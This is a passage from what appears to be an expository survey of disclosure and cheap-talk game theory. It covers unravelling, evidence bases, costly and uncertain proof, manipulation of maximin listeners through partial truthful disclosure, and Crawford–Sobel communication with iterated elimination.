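A *worst-case type* for a set of types is a member that no other member wants to masquerade as. In the set {U, D}, it is D. If listeners attribute any unexpected message to a worst-case type among the types that could have sent it, nobody gains by sending it. This turns Milgrom's idea of scepticism into a rule that an analyst can apply to any such game.

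Hagenbach and colleagues prove that a fully revealing equilibrium in which listeners always attribute a deviation to a single type exists if and only if two conditions hold for every player:

- Every message has a worst-case type among the types that could send it.
- Every type has a message of his own for which he is the worst-case type. They call such a collection of messages an *evidence base*.

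As the second condition shows, unravelling requires only type U to have a proof. Type D doesn't need one, because silence already identifies him.

Full disclosure can fail when the people who need evidence lack it, as in an example from Wu. A firm can hire a worker into finance or accounting, or reject him. The worker prefers finance to accounting and accounting to rejection, while the firm wants financial analysts in finance, accountants in accounting and no unskilled workers. Analysts and accountants both hold a degree that proves they are skilled but not in what. Accountants want to pass for analysts, and analysts can't prove that they aren't accountants, so there is no evidence base. In the best equilibrium, the firm learns who is skilled, but half of the accountants claim to be analysts. Full disclosure would still fail if accountants had their own certificate, because the analysts are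 the ones who need one.

The first condition holds if the arrows never form a cycle. Full disclosure then requires only an evidence base for each player, which extra messages can't destroy. Hagenbach and colleagues list several conditions that rule out cycles. In the simplest, which covers the sellers of Grossman and Milgrom, everybody always wants to seem a higher type. A more general one is *single crossing differences*: if a player gains by appearing as a higher type rather than a lower one, so would anyone whose true type is higher. They use a closely related condition to show that committee members can share all their evidence in a debate before voting, under any voting rule short of unanimity. That result assumes the members' types are independent.

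Cycles can arise when listeners don't know which way a speaker is biased. In another of their examples, an expert favours policy A or policy B and has evidence for A or B, but only she knows which policy she favours. An expert who favours A but has evidence for B wants to be mistaken for one who favours B but has evidence for A, because the listener would then choose A. The second type likewise wants to be mistaken for the first, so if the expert shows nothing, the listener has no worst-case type to assume. The listener can still enforce full disclosure by answering silence with the status quo, but only if the expert likes the status quo even less than the policy she opposes, and the listener likes it at least as much as choosing between A and B at random.

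These results are about whether a fully revealing equilibrium exists, so they don't rule out universal silence at p = 1/2. Wu notes the same distinction. The results also assume that everyone hears every statement, whereas players in Witzel and colleagues' model may talk in separate groups.

### When proof is costly

Now suppose that proving his type reduces Row's payoff by c, where c is between 0 and 2. Type D gets 1 − c from disclosure and at least 1 from silence, so even strict dominance eliminates disclosure for him. For type U, neither message now dominates the other, because disclosure gives him 3 − c, while silence gives him 3 if Column answers with L and 1 if she answers with R.

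If p is below 1/3, Column answers silence with R even if she thinks both types are silent, so type U proves his type despite the cost. If p is above 1/3, elimination stops, because her best answer to silence depends on whether type U is silent. Both types staying silent is then an equilibrium, and so is type U proving his type while Column answers silence with R. So with even a tiny cost of proof, elimination no longer gives the prediction that weak dominance gave at p = 1/2.

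Economists usually study costs in a model that goes back to Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, describe it in terms of a manager who knows the value x of a firm and wants investors to put a high price on it. If she discloses x, she receives x − c. If she doesn't, she receives a price P that investors set without knowing x. She discloses when x − c is at least P, so investors who understand this set

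P = E[x | x < P + c],

the average value of the firms that keep quiet. Suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and c is 10. The equation gives P = 10, and managers whose firms are worth less than 20 stay silent. If c were 0, P would be 0 and everyone would disclose.

Costs by themselves don't imply withholding, contrary to what Bertomeu and colleagues call a common belief. They show that, when the lowest possible value is zero, full disclosure is an equilibrium exactly when the cost of proof never exceeds the firm's value. They also construct a fully revealing equilibrium for cases where proof costs more than the firm is worth. In it, managers who can't afford proof publicly spend an amount equal to the firm's value, which reveals that value and leaves them with nothing. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that managers would settle on this outcome.

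The model often has several equilibria, so the paper proposes a test for choosing among them. An equilibrium fails if some managers could ask for their silence to be read more favourably, and that reading would be accurate given who would gain from it. When a partly silent equilibrium and a full-disclosure equilibrium both exist, the test always selects the partly silent one.

We can apply the same test to the two-type game at p = 1/2. If proof has a cost c, both types would gain if Column answered silence with L, since type U would save c and type D would gain 2. Column would then be right to answer with L, so the disclosure equilibrium fails the test. If proof is free, only type D would gain, and Column would have no reason to answer with L, so the disclosure equilibrium passes.

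### When the speaker may have no proof

Silence is also harder to interpret when the speaker might have nothing to show. In Bertomeu and colleagues' summary of Dye (1985), a person can't prove that he lacks information, so someone with bad news can pretend to have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unravelling fails in many later models for the same reason: the amount of evidence is uncertain, and the sender can't prove that she lacks it.

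In the two-type game, suppose that Row always knows his type but has no proof of it with probability q, whichever type he is. Proof is free again. The first three rounds are as before for anyone who has proof. Type U discloses if he can, and type D keeps quiet. But Column now hears silence in two cases:

- Row is type U and has no proof, which has probability pq.
- Row is type D, which has probability 1 − p.

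Answering silence with L earns her 2 in the first case, and answering with R earns her 1 in the second. She therefore chooses L when

2pq > 1 − p.

Type D then gets 3 from silence instead of 1. The least doubt that makes withholding pay is q = (1 − p)/2p:

| Probability of type U (p) | Withholding pays type D if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | never |
| 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 9/10 | 1/18 |

When Row is probably type U, a little doubt about whether he has proof is enough to protect type D. At p = 1/4 no amount of doubt helps type D, because Column would answer R even if nobody had proof.

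Doubt also hurts others. At p = 1/2, Column's expected payoff falls from 1.5 when q is 0 to 1 when q is 1/2, and stays at 1 for higher q. When q is below 1/2, a type U without proof gets 1 instead of 3, because Column mistakes him for type D.

The last step needs probabilities. In the purely ordinal model of Witzel and colleagues, Column would know only that silence can come from either type, so she would eliminate neither reply. Prudent rationalizability, as Li and Schipper define it, requires the buyer to give some probability to every quality that remains possible, but doesn't fix how much. So an analyst has to add p and q as restrictions on what Column believes. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) builds restrictions on players' initial beliefs into a version of the procedure.

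The sharp threshold in the table again comes from Column having only two actions. In the manager's case, where the price can move gradually, any doubt at all protects some bad news. With values spread evenly between 0 and 100, free disclosure and a probability q that the manager has no evidence, the price after silence works out as

P = 100 · √q / (1 + √q).

If a quarter of managers have no evidence, P, the price of a firm whose manager says nothing, is about 33. Managers who know their firms are worth less than that stay silent. Even if only 1% have no evidence, P is about 9.

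Bertomeu and colleagues treat investors' uncertainty about whether a manager has evidence as a special case of costly disclosure, in which disclosure costs nothing if she has evidence and infinitely much if she doesn't. Their general model allows any random cost that only the manager knows. Some managers with good news therefore keep quiet because their costs are high, and some with fairly bad news disclose it because their costs are low. The researchers estimate the model on managers' forecasts of their firms' earnings. A substantial share of these forecasts were negative surprises, which classical models without random costs would rule out.

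### Evidence passed down the generations

In Dye's model, a speaker withholds less as they become more likely to have evidence. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) finds the opposite when people pass evidence along a chain.

In their model, each agent sees one verifiable signal about whether effort pays. With probability δ he also receives the signals his predecessor chose to pass on, and otherwise he receives none of them. He decides how hard to work and then which of his signals to give his successor. Each agent benefits from his successor's effort, so he wants the successor to be optimistic. One of their examples is parents who tell their children stories about hard work, some from their own lives and some they heard from their own parents.

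Better transmission need not produce fuller disclosure. Antić and Pei prove that when δ is close enough to 1, agents conceal everything except the most favourable kind of signal. An agent who shows one more good signal also reveals that the chain is longer, which means there was one more stretch in which earlier agents may have hidden bad signals. These stretches are likely to be longer when transmission is better. This doesn't happen in Dye's model, because a speaker who discloses has no other information to withhold.

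An example with made-up numbers shows how the two effects compare. Suppose that there are three kinds of signal, with these probabilities:

| Signal | If effort pays | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Mild | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Taken by itself, a mild signal multiplies the odds that effort pays by 0.4/0.3, or 4/3. If agents normally pass on strong and mild signals and hide bad ones, the formula in the paper says that the extra stretch of possible bad signals multiplies the odds by

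(1 − 0.6δ) / (1 − 0.2δ).

Showing a mild signal helps only if the product of the two numbers is at least 1, which requires δ to be at most 5/9. When δ is close to 1, the second number is close to 1/2. Showing a mild signal would then cut the odds by about a third, so agents withhold it.

The theorem applies only to strict equilibria, in which each agent's choice is better for him than any other, and it requires one of two further conditions. Either a successor becomes more optimistic when a better signal replaces a worse one, or agents disclose exactly the signals above some threshold. Without these conditions, there are equilibria in which agents pass on only the second-best kind of signal, because successors would read anything else as a sign that much is hidden. Antić and Pei consider such beliefs unreasonable, though successors would sometimes be better informed in those equilibria.

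Antić and Pei also look at the most informative equilibrium in which all agents use the same fixed threshold. There, the information that an agent can expect to inherit rises steadily as transmission improves (as δ increases), even though disclosure becomes more selective and fewer kinds of signal reach him.

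## Choosing which truths to tell a cautious or literal listener

In the disclosure models so far, the listener considers what else the speaker could have shown her. A literal listener uses the content of a message but infers nothing from the speaker's choice to send it. A speaker with several truths to tell her can pick the ones that lead her to act as he wants. The two-type game can't model this, because Row can only stay silent or tell the whole truth, so we need games with more moves.

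### A listener who judges by the worst case

How a literal listener acts on a message depends on how she makes decisions when she is unsure. Sergei Artemov (2009), in a lecture also titled *Knowledge and Games*, proposed that a rational player who doesn't know the odds should choose the move with the highest known minimum payoff. In his example, mission control can send a tired crew, for a payoff of 1, or a fresh crew whose captain may be coming down with German measles. The fresh crew brings 2 if the captain stays well and 0 if he falls ill. Mission control knows only that it will get at least 0 from the fresh crew, so it sends the tired one.

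Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study how someone could exploit a player who reasons this way. Players A and B take turns choosing between two moves. A does not reliably know whether B is rational, so she judges each move by its *guaranteed payoff*, the lowest payoff it could still lead to (*maximin* reasoning). B knows she does this, and before play starts he can truthfully disclose some of his future moves. A then ignores the branches he has ruled out.

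In their first example, each player moves once:

| A's move | B's reply | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | First | 0 | less than 3 |
| Left | Second | 2 | 3 |
| Right | First | 1 | less than 2 |
| Right | Second | 3 | 2 |

If B says nothing, A is guaranteed at least 0 by going left and at least 1 by going right, so she goes right. B then gives the reply he prefers, and A gets 3 while B gets 2. Now suppose B discloses that he will give the second reply if she goes left. Her guarantee on the left rises from 0 to 2, so she goes left, and B gets 3 instead of 2. A gets 2 instead of 3, even though the disclosure raised the payoff she can count on from 1 to 2.

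B hasn't lied, but he has withheld what he would do on the right. If he disclosed that too, A would compare 2 with 3 and go right, and B would get 2, the same as if he had said nothing. He does best by disclosing one move and withholding the other. Gerbrandy's *Communication strategies in games* (2007) studies the value of information by combining game theory with dynamic epistemic logic, a logic of how announcements change what agents know. Artemov and Prud'homme credit Gerbrandy with showing that partial disclosure can be strictly better than full disclosure.

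Artemov's lecture includes a three-player game in which the speaker, B, profits without making a move. Going left guarantees A at least 2, and would in fact get her 4. B truthfully tells her that C is rational, and she works out that going right guarantees 3. She goes right and gets 3, while B gets 4. C also gains, so he has no reason to tell A that B is rational too.

Such disclosures don't work in strictly competitive games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. B's preferred reply is always the worst one for A. Her guarantee is already based on that reply, so hearing about it changes nothing.

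Truthful disclosure also can't leave A with less than her original guarantee. Ruling out branches can only raise a move's worst case or leave it unchanged, and if B keeps his word, A gets at least the worst case she has calculated. She can lose only what she would otherwise have received above her guarantee, such as the difference between 3 and 2 in the first example.

### Which outcomes B can bring about

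In a longer game, A must also anticipate her own later choices. She assumes that at each later turn she will take the branch with the higher guarantee, and that B might make any move he hasn't ruled out. Artemov and Prud'homme call an outcome *inducible* if A would follow the path to it once B had disclosed all his moves along that path. For her to follow it, the path must have a strictly higher guarantee than the alternative at each of her turns.

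They illustrate this with a game in which each player moves twice, starting with A. It has 16 outcomes, which give A payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 15, from left to right. Without any disclosure, her guarantee at the start is 2 on the left and 10 on the right. Only the outcomes 10, 11, 14 and 15 are inducible:

- Outcomes 0 to 7 are on the left, where even the best of them gives her less than the 10 she can secure on the right.
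- To reach 8 or 9, she would have to go left at her second turn, when going right would guarantee her 10.
- To reach 12 or 13, she would have to go left when going right would guarantee her 14.

B doesn't need to disclose anything in this game. A goes right at both her turns anyway, so B can reach any of the four outcomes by choosing his own moves.

Another example does require disclosure. A can guarantee herself 6 by going right at the start, but B wants an outcome on the left that gives her 9 and him 15. He discloses the two moves he would make on the way there. One rules out an outcome that gives A 2, and the other rules out a group of outcomes, the worst of which gives her 1. Her guarantee on the left becomes 9, so she goes left.

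The paper proves that in games of this kind with n turns for each player (depth 2n), B can bring about any inducible outcome with at most n disclosures. In the proof, B discloses his move at each of his n turns on the path to the outcome. By the definition of "inducible", A then prefers the path at each of her turns, and B follows it because his disclosures are truthful. When n is 10, ten disclosures are enough, even though the game has over a million outcomes and about 700,000 points at which B might have to move.

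The theorem adds little, despite the striking contrast in size, because the definition already assumes that these disclosures persuade A. Finding the best inducible outcome for B is harder. Artemov and Prud'homme leave this problem open, noting that the number of paths grows exponentially and that even checking a single path is not trivial.

Their definitions do allow a shortcut. Once B has disclosed all his moves on a path, following it guarantees A exactly the payoff at its end. So an outcome is inducible if and only if it gives A more than the payoff guaranteed by each branch she turns down on the way. An analyst can calculate these guaranteed payoffs in one backward pass through the tree, then check the outcomes in a forward pass. This avoids repeating A's reasoning for every path, though the tree may still be enormous.

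Artemov and Prud'homme also ask whether B could use disclosures about moves off the path. If he makes all his disclosures before play, the ones about off-path moves don't let him reach any more outcomes, because they can only raise the guarantees of branches he wants A to turn down.

### What holds B to a disclosed move

In the first example, B has no reason to break his word, because he prefers the reply he disclosed. If we swap A's two payoffs on the left, the reply B prefers gives her 0. Disclosing that reply still guarantees her only 0 on the left, so she goes right. Artemov and Prud'homme conclude that neither outcome on the left is inducible.

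This is correct if B can disclose only moves he would want to make anyway. But the paper's formal definition of "inducible" doesn't depend on B's payoffs, so B could disclose the other reply, which gives A 2, and she would go left. He would then have to give a reply he doesn't want to give. So the theorem covers commitments, which need something to enforce them, as well as forecasts.

*Games with Communication* (Aucher, Maubert and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a listener can lose by trusting a promise. A can go left, which gives her 1 and B 0. If she goes right, B can either take 100 and leave her with 0, or give them both 99. B tells her that he will choose 99 each, and she trusts him and goes right. But he can then gain 1 by breaking his word, which would leave A with 0 instead of the 1 she could have secured by going left.

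Artemov and Prud'homme assume that B must be truthful. They mention legal and financial rules that require accurate disclosure of future actions, which might make this assumption realistic. To find out whether B's disclosures need enforcement, an analyst can compare B's payoffs from keeping and breaking his word at each of his turns on the path. In the example where B aims for 15, breaking his word would get him at most 9, so his disclosure needs no enforcement. If B would gain by breaking his word and nothing prevents him, A has only a statement of intent, which may be false.

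### If A asks why B told her

Even if A can trust what B discloses, she might wonder why he disclosed it. In the first example, he told her what he would do if she went left, but not what he would do if she went right. Suppose she knows that he wants her to go left, but doesn't know whether he would give her 1 or 3 if she went right.

If B would give A 1 on the right, he loses nothing by disclosing that too, because she would compare 2 with 1 and still go left. Disclosing it also protects him in case she would otherwise suspect that the right is better. If he would give her 3 there, he prefers to keep quiet. A can therefore use the same weak dominance argument that made silence unravel in the two-type game. She concludes that B's silence about the right means she would get 3 there, so she goes right and his partial disclosure fails.

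However, a cautious A needs to be certain of this. If she thinks it's at all possible that B would give her 1 and didn't mention it, her guarantee on the right is still 1, and she goes left. A listener who maximized her average payoff would go right as soon as she thought 3 was more likely than 1. So caution protects A from bad outcomes, but it also makes it harder for her to act on a suspicion that B is hiding something good.

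A could also ask B what he would do if she went right. In *Question–Answer Games*, Ågotnes, van Benthem and colleagues study players who each ask the other a question and must answer truthfully with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Players can't refuse to answer, so the questioner decides what the other player reveals. If A knew which question to ask and B had to answer, she would learn that going right would get her 3, and she would do so.

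### Listeners who are not cautious

In *The power of knowledge in games*, Parikh, Taşdemir and Witzel (2013) consider listeners with other attitudes to uncertainty. A *conservative* player judges each move by its worst possible outcome, as A does. An *aggressive* player judges it by its best, and a *moderate* player by an intermediate one, such as the median. None of them plays a strictly dominated strategy, so strict elimination is valid for all three. They differ only in how they choose among the remaining strategies.

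The same disclosure can therefore work on one listener and fail with another. In the first example, B's disclosure about the left has these effects:

| How A judges a move | Left, before and after disclosure | Right | What A does after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 0, then 2 | 1 | Switches to left |
| Average outcome | 1, then 2 | 2 | Is indifferent |
| Best outcome | 2, then 2 | 3 | Still goes right |

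B could make an aggressive A go left only by convincing her that she won't get 3 on the right. To do that, he would have to commit to the reply that gives her 1, which he wouldn't want to carry out.

In the two-type game, Column's attitude matters if Row says nothing and she infers nothing from his silence. If she is aggressive, she plays L at any value of p, hoping for a payoff of 2, so type D gets 3 by keeping quiet even at p = 1/4. A conservative Column can't decide, because each of her actions could leave her with 0. Artemov and Prud'homme exclude ties like this from their model.

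In Parikh and colleagues' model, the person who controls the information is an outsider. This *knowledge manipulator* makes no moves in the game, but she gets a payoff that depends on how it ends, and she decides what the players know. In one of their examples, a wife chooses between Bach and Stravinsky, and then her husband chooses. The wife's payoff comes first:

| | Husband chooses Bach | Husband chooses Stravinsky |
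|---|---|---|
| **Wife chooses Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Wife chooses Stravinsky** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

The wife knows her husband's payoffs and attitude, and whether he will see her choice. If he will, she chooses Bach and he follows. If he won't and he is conservative, he chooses Bach because it guarantees him at least 1, while Stravinsky could leave him with 0. She expects this and chooses Bach too. If he is aggressive, he chooses Stravinsky because it could give him 3, so she has to choose it too. A manipulator who wants them to end up at Stravinsky should therefore keep an aggressive husband from seeing his wife's choice. With a conservative husband, the manipulator can't change the outcome, because the couple chooses Bach whether or not he sees her choice.

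Sometimes the manipulator can't predict the result. In another of their games, two players each choose left or right. Each gets 4 if both choose left, 3 if both choose right, 1 if only the first player chooses left, and 0 if only the second does. The second player is conservative and doesn't see the first player's choice. If we work out his choice first, he goes right, because his worst payoff there is 1 rather than 0, and the first player follows. But if we start with the first player and she is also conservative, she goes left, and the second player follows. Parikh and colleagues ensure a unique outcome by assuming that the players can be put in an order in which nobody knows the payoffs of anyone above him.

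They also assume that players trust the manipulator and don't think about her motives. Pradeep Dubey pointed out that the manipulator can be treated as another player, with her signals as moves. The researchers prefer to keep her outside the game because her real-life role is different. But if the players know what she wants, they have the same reason as A to ask why she is telling them something.

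A speaker can also use vagueness to exploit a listener who goes by averages. In a second example from Aucher and colleagues, A can secure 60 with her first move. B wants her to make her other move, after which he will choose an option that gives her 50 and him 100. If he told her this plan, she would take the 60, so he tells her that he will either choose this option or take another route that ends well for her. This is true, and it rules out only a third plan. A's average payoff over the two remaining plans is more than 60, so she makes the move B wants.

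This would fail with a cautious listener, who would notice that she might get 50. It would also fail with a listener who chooses the strategy that is most often her best reply, because each of B's two possible plans makes a different strategy best. For this reason, Aucher and colleagues make the listener's rule a separate part of their model. They also represent what A believes about B's whole strategy, rather than just deleting branches, because B's statements may be conditional or conflict.

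### Goals about what others know

Some speakers care about who knows what, rather than what the listener does. *What will they say?* (Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch, 2010) studies *public announcement games*, in which each player has a goal such as "Bill knows my secret and Cath doesn't". All players simultaneously announce something they know to be true. Everyone then rules out the situations in which any of the announcements would be false, and each player gets 1 if their goal is now true and 0 otherwise.

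In the main example, Ann knows whether a statement a is true, and Bill knows whether b is true. Both know that at least one of the statements is true, which leaves three possible situations. Ann doesn't want Bill to know whether a is true unless she knows whether b is, and Bill doesn't want Ann to know whether b is true unless he knows whether a is. If both statements are true, there are two equilibria, one where they both reveal what they know and one where they both keep quiet. But neither knows that both statements are true. Ann thinks b might be false, in which case Bill already knows that a is true.

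Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch therefore give each player a plan for everything they might know, and average over the three situations. The table shows in how many of these Ann and Bill achieve their goals, with Ann's number first:

| When Ann reveals what she knows | Bill: never | Bill: only if b is false | Bill: only if b is true | Bill: always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
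| **Only if a is false** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Only if a is true** | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Always** | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |

Half of the 16 combinations are Nash equilibria, including the one where both always speak and the one where neither ever does. For Ann, the top two rows are equally good, and each weakly dominates the bottom two. The same is true of Bill's first two columns. Iterated elimination of weakly dominated strategies therefore leaves the four combinations in which neither reveals that their own statement is true. Eliminating only strictly dominated strategies removes nothing, because Ann does just as well with the bottom rows if Bill always speaks.

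The payoffs in the table are for literal listeners, who learn only what is announced. Suppose Ann speaks only when a is false, and Bill never speaks. If Ann says nothing, Bill could work out that a is true, but a literal listener doesn't. If he did, Ann would achieve her goal in one situation instead of two.

Some goals give a player no reason to withhold information. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch call a goal *positive* if it requires only that certain facts hold and that certain people know certain things, and never that someone doesn't know something. They prove that a player with a positive goal can never do better than by announcing everything they know. Announcements only rule out situations, so they can't destroy knowledge that someone already has. Ann's goal isn't positive, because keeping Bill ignorant is one way to achieve it.

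An outsider may also use true announcements to make a group's behaviour more predictable. In *Stabilizing Boolean Games by Sharing Information*, Grant, Kraus and colleagues give the example of Bob, who wrongly believes that Alice likes him and wants to be wherever she is. Alice wants to go to the pub if Bob stays at home, and to stay at home if he goes to the pub. No outcome is stable, because one of them always wants to switch. If a friend tells Bob that Alice doesn't like him, he stays at home to save money, Alice goes to the pub, and neither wants to switch.

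Here too, telling a player more truths can be worse than telling him fewer. In a variant, the first player can achieve his goal only if at least one of two facts holds. He believes that the first holds and the second doesn't, but in fact the first is false and the second is true. Telling him that the first is false makes him give up, which stabilizes the game. If he then learns that the second is true, he again thinks his goal is possible, and the game becomes unstable.

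### Which listener to assume

An analyst has to make one assumption about whether the listener infers anything from the speaker's choice of message, and another about how the listener decides under the uncertainty that remains.

A listener can draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of what to say only if she knows something about what he wants and what else he could have said. Assuming that she takes messages literally is reasonable when she doesn't know these things, or when she is a program that uses messages only to update a list of possibilities. It is also reasonable when the speaker had no choice, for instance because a rule fixed what he had to report. If an experienced buyer faces a seller who could have proved the quality of his goods, the analysis should let her draw conclusions from his silence.

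As a decision rule, worst-case reasoning fits a listener who has no idea of the odds or can't tolerate the worst outcome. If she has seen many similar cases, she probably has a good idea of the odds, and averaging over the outcomes fits better. Aggressive reasoning fits someone who cares mainly about the best prize, such as a buyer of lottery tickets.

Mistakes show up in different ways:

| Wrong assumption | What the analyst sees |
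|---|---|
| The listener is literal, but she reads the choice of message | Selective disclosures work less well than predicted, and she asks about what the speaker left out |
| She reads the choice of message, but she is literal | Speakers with bad news keep quiet and do better than predicted |
| She is cautious, but she goes by averages | Removing the worst outcome of a move fails to persuade her, while vague promises succeed |

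Payoffs alone do not always show whether a listener is literal. In the two-type game with provable messages, at p = 1/2, type D can get 3 from silence either because Column infers nothing from it or because type U is also silent. A more direct test is to give listeners the same true message twice, telling them once that the speaker chose it and once that it was drawn at random. A literal listener will act the same way both times.

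## Allowing lies about private preferences

Now suppose Row can't prove anything. Before the players act, he makes a cheap talk claim, either "I am type U" or "I am type D". He can make either claim whatever his type.

Since both types of Row want Column to play L, both would make whichever claim makes her more likely to play it. The obvious result is that both say "I am type U". Column learns nothing from this, so she plays L if p is above 1/3 and R if it is below.

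Type D lies but gains nothing by it. At p = 1/2 Column would have played L without hearing from him, and at p = 1/4 she plays R anyway. His lie hurts type U at p = 1/4, because it keeps Column from believing the claim that would have helped U. Column earns what she would earn without any talk.

All other equilibria, such as one where both types say "I am type D", lead to the same payoffs. Column's beliefs after each claim must average to p, weighted by how often Row makes that claim, so at least one claim leaves her belief on the same side of 1/3 as p. Column must then reply the same way to every other claim Row makes, or Row would stop making one of them.

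### How much a biased sender can reveal

Row always wants L, whatever his type, so talk can't be useful. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender and a receiver whose interests partly overlap. The sender knows a number t between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses an action a after hearing from him. In their best-known example, all values of t are equally likely, the receiver loses (a − t)², and the sender loses (a − t − b)². The receiver wants the action to equal t, and the sender wants it to be higher by b, his *bias*. For example, the sender might be a department head who knows what a project needs and would like slightly more.

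He can't simply report t. If she believed exact reports, he would report t + b. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium he tells her, in effect, only which of several intervals t lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

We can find the intervals from the types at the borders. Call the borders t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. When the receiver learns that t is between two borders, she chooses the midpoint. A sender exactly at the border tᵢ has to be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so the action he wants, tᵢ + b, must be halfway between the two midpoints:

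tᵢ + b = (tᵢ₋₁ + 2tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁) / 4.

Rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it, which means that the receiver gets more precise information about low values than about high ones. If the first of N intervals has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, and this must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

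2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two intervals and 1.2 with three, so at most two intervals are possible. The first interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The sender reveals whether t is above or below 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. For b = 0.05, three intervals are possible, with cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47. Once b reaches 1/4, the sender can't tell the receiver anything useful.

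The sender can put all this in true statements. If t is 0.9, he can say "t is at least 0.3", which is true but withholds the rest. Both players are better off on average than if he said nothing, as their expected losses at b = 0.1 show:

| | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| She learns nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| She learns whether t is above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| She learns t exactly | 0 | 0.01 |

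The bottom row shows that the sender would also do best, on average, if he could commit to telling the whole truth. He can't, because once he knows t he would rather exaggerate, and she knows he would.

Crawford and Sobel also show that whenever N intervals are possible, so is every smaller number. At b = 0.1 there is also a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the sender's words are unrelated to t and the receiver ignores them. The theory doesn't determine which words go with which interval. Senders with t below 0.3 could say "high" and those above it "low", as long as the receiver understood them that way.

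### Why strict elimination can't remove a message

Since there are several equilibria, we might hope that elimination would choose between them. Strict dominance can't, because it never removes a single message when we add cheap talk to a finite game. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take an equilibrium of the game without talk. Every finite game has one, if we allow players to randomize.
2. Collect all the sender's plans in which each type sends any message at all and then plays his part of that equilibrium. Add the receiver's plans that ignore what he said and play her part.
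3. If the receiver ignores messages, every message earns the sender the same, so all his plans in the collection are best replies to hers. If all his types send the same message, she learns nothing from it, so her plans are best replies to his.
4. A plan that is a best reply to something can't be strictly dominated. Nothing in the collection therefore goes in the first round, and since the whole collection is still there in the second round, nothing goes then either.

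In the two-type game at p = 1/2, the collection includes Column's plan of always playing L and plans for Row in which either type tells the truth or lies. If we let Row stay silent, silence also survives. The argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it holds even when the players want exactly the same thing.

Weak dominance doesn't remove any messages in the two-type game either, because Row's better claim depends on Column's plan. If she answers "I am type U" with L and "I am type D" with R, he does better claiming to be type U, but if she does the reverse, he does better claiming to be type D. In the reverse plan, Column treats the two sentences as if they had swapped meanings, and nothing in the model so far rules that out.

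### Assuming a shared language

Lo (2006), in *Common Knowledge of Language and Iterative Admissibility in Cheap Talk Games*, starts elimination by excluding such plans. In the opening example, a pirate called Rob must sail west or east to find treasure. He thinks there is a 2/3 chance it is in the west. Sally, a witch, knows where it is and tells him to go "west" or "east". If he finds it, he gets 1 and she gets 2. Otherwise, they get nothing.

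Rob has four plans: always go west, always go east, follow Sally's advice, or do the opposite. Lo assumes it is common knowledge that Rob won't do the opposite, because both of them speak English, though he can still ignore her. If the treasure is in the west, saying "west" is now at least as good for Sally as saying "east" whatever Rob does, and it is better if he follows her advice. The same goes for "east" if the treasure is in the east. So Sally tells the truth by weak dominance, and Rob then follows her advice.

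We need to both exclude the opposite plan and use weak dominance. If we exclude the opposite plan but use only strict dominance, Sally might still say anything, because Rob might be ignoring her. If we use weak dominance but allow the opposite plan, it might be best for her to say "east" when she means west.

For games like Crawford and Sobel's, Lo treats each message as a recommended action and puts two conditions on the receiver's plan:

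- **Literal meaning.** If any message would get her to take action a, then the message "take action a" does.
- **Convexity.** If two messages lead her to the same action, so does every message between them.

Together these imply that a higher recommendation never leads to a lower action. The sender can still say anything, and the receiver can still ignore him. The language assumption does not rule out any equilibrium outcome.

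In the two-type game, we can similarly assume that "I am type U" never makes Column less likely to play L than "I am type D" does. She then has three plans left: always play L, always play R, or believe what Row says. For both types, claiming to be type U now weakly dominates claiming to be type D, so both say "I am type U" and Column chooses based on the prior odds of each type. The assumption leads type D to lie, while Sally is honest, because he gains from being mistaken for the other type and she doesn't.

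A drawback of Lo's method is that the language conditions restrict whole plans and can force the receiver to give a reply that isn't her best after some message. In one of Lo's examples, babbling is the only equilibrium of the original game, yet the elimination leads to a single outcome in which different types get different actions. Lo therefore developed a second procedure that takes account of the receiver's incentives after each message.

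### Eliminating with ordered messages

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik, Lo, Sobel et al., 2022) makes the simpler assumption that messages have a known order, such as "low" and "high", and that both players use *monotonic* strategies. A sender with a higher t never sends a lower message, and the receiver never answers a higher message with a lower action.

Take b = 0.1 again, with only the messages "low" and "high". The sender's plan is then just a cutoff, below which he says "low" and above which he says "high". The receiver's plan is an action for each message. The elimination alternates between them:

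1. Whatever the cutoff is, the senders who say "high" range from there up to 1, so the best reply to "high" is at least 0.5. We remove plans with a lower reply. In the same way, the best reply to "low" is at most 0.5, so we remove plans with a higher one.
2. The sender wants the cutoff where t + 0.1 is halfway between the two replies. The lowest replies left are 0 and 0.5, which give a cutoff of 0.15. The highest are 0.5 and 1, which give 0.65. We remove all cutoffs outside this range.
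3. If the cutoff is between 0.15 and 0.65, the best reply to "low" is between 0.075 and 0.325, and the best reply to "high" is between 0.575 and 0.825. We remove plans with replies outside these ranges.

Further rounds repeat the last two steps with narrower ranges:

| After round | Cutoffs left | Replies to "low" left | Replies to "high" left |
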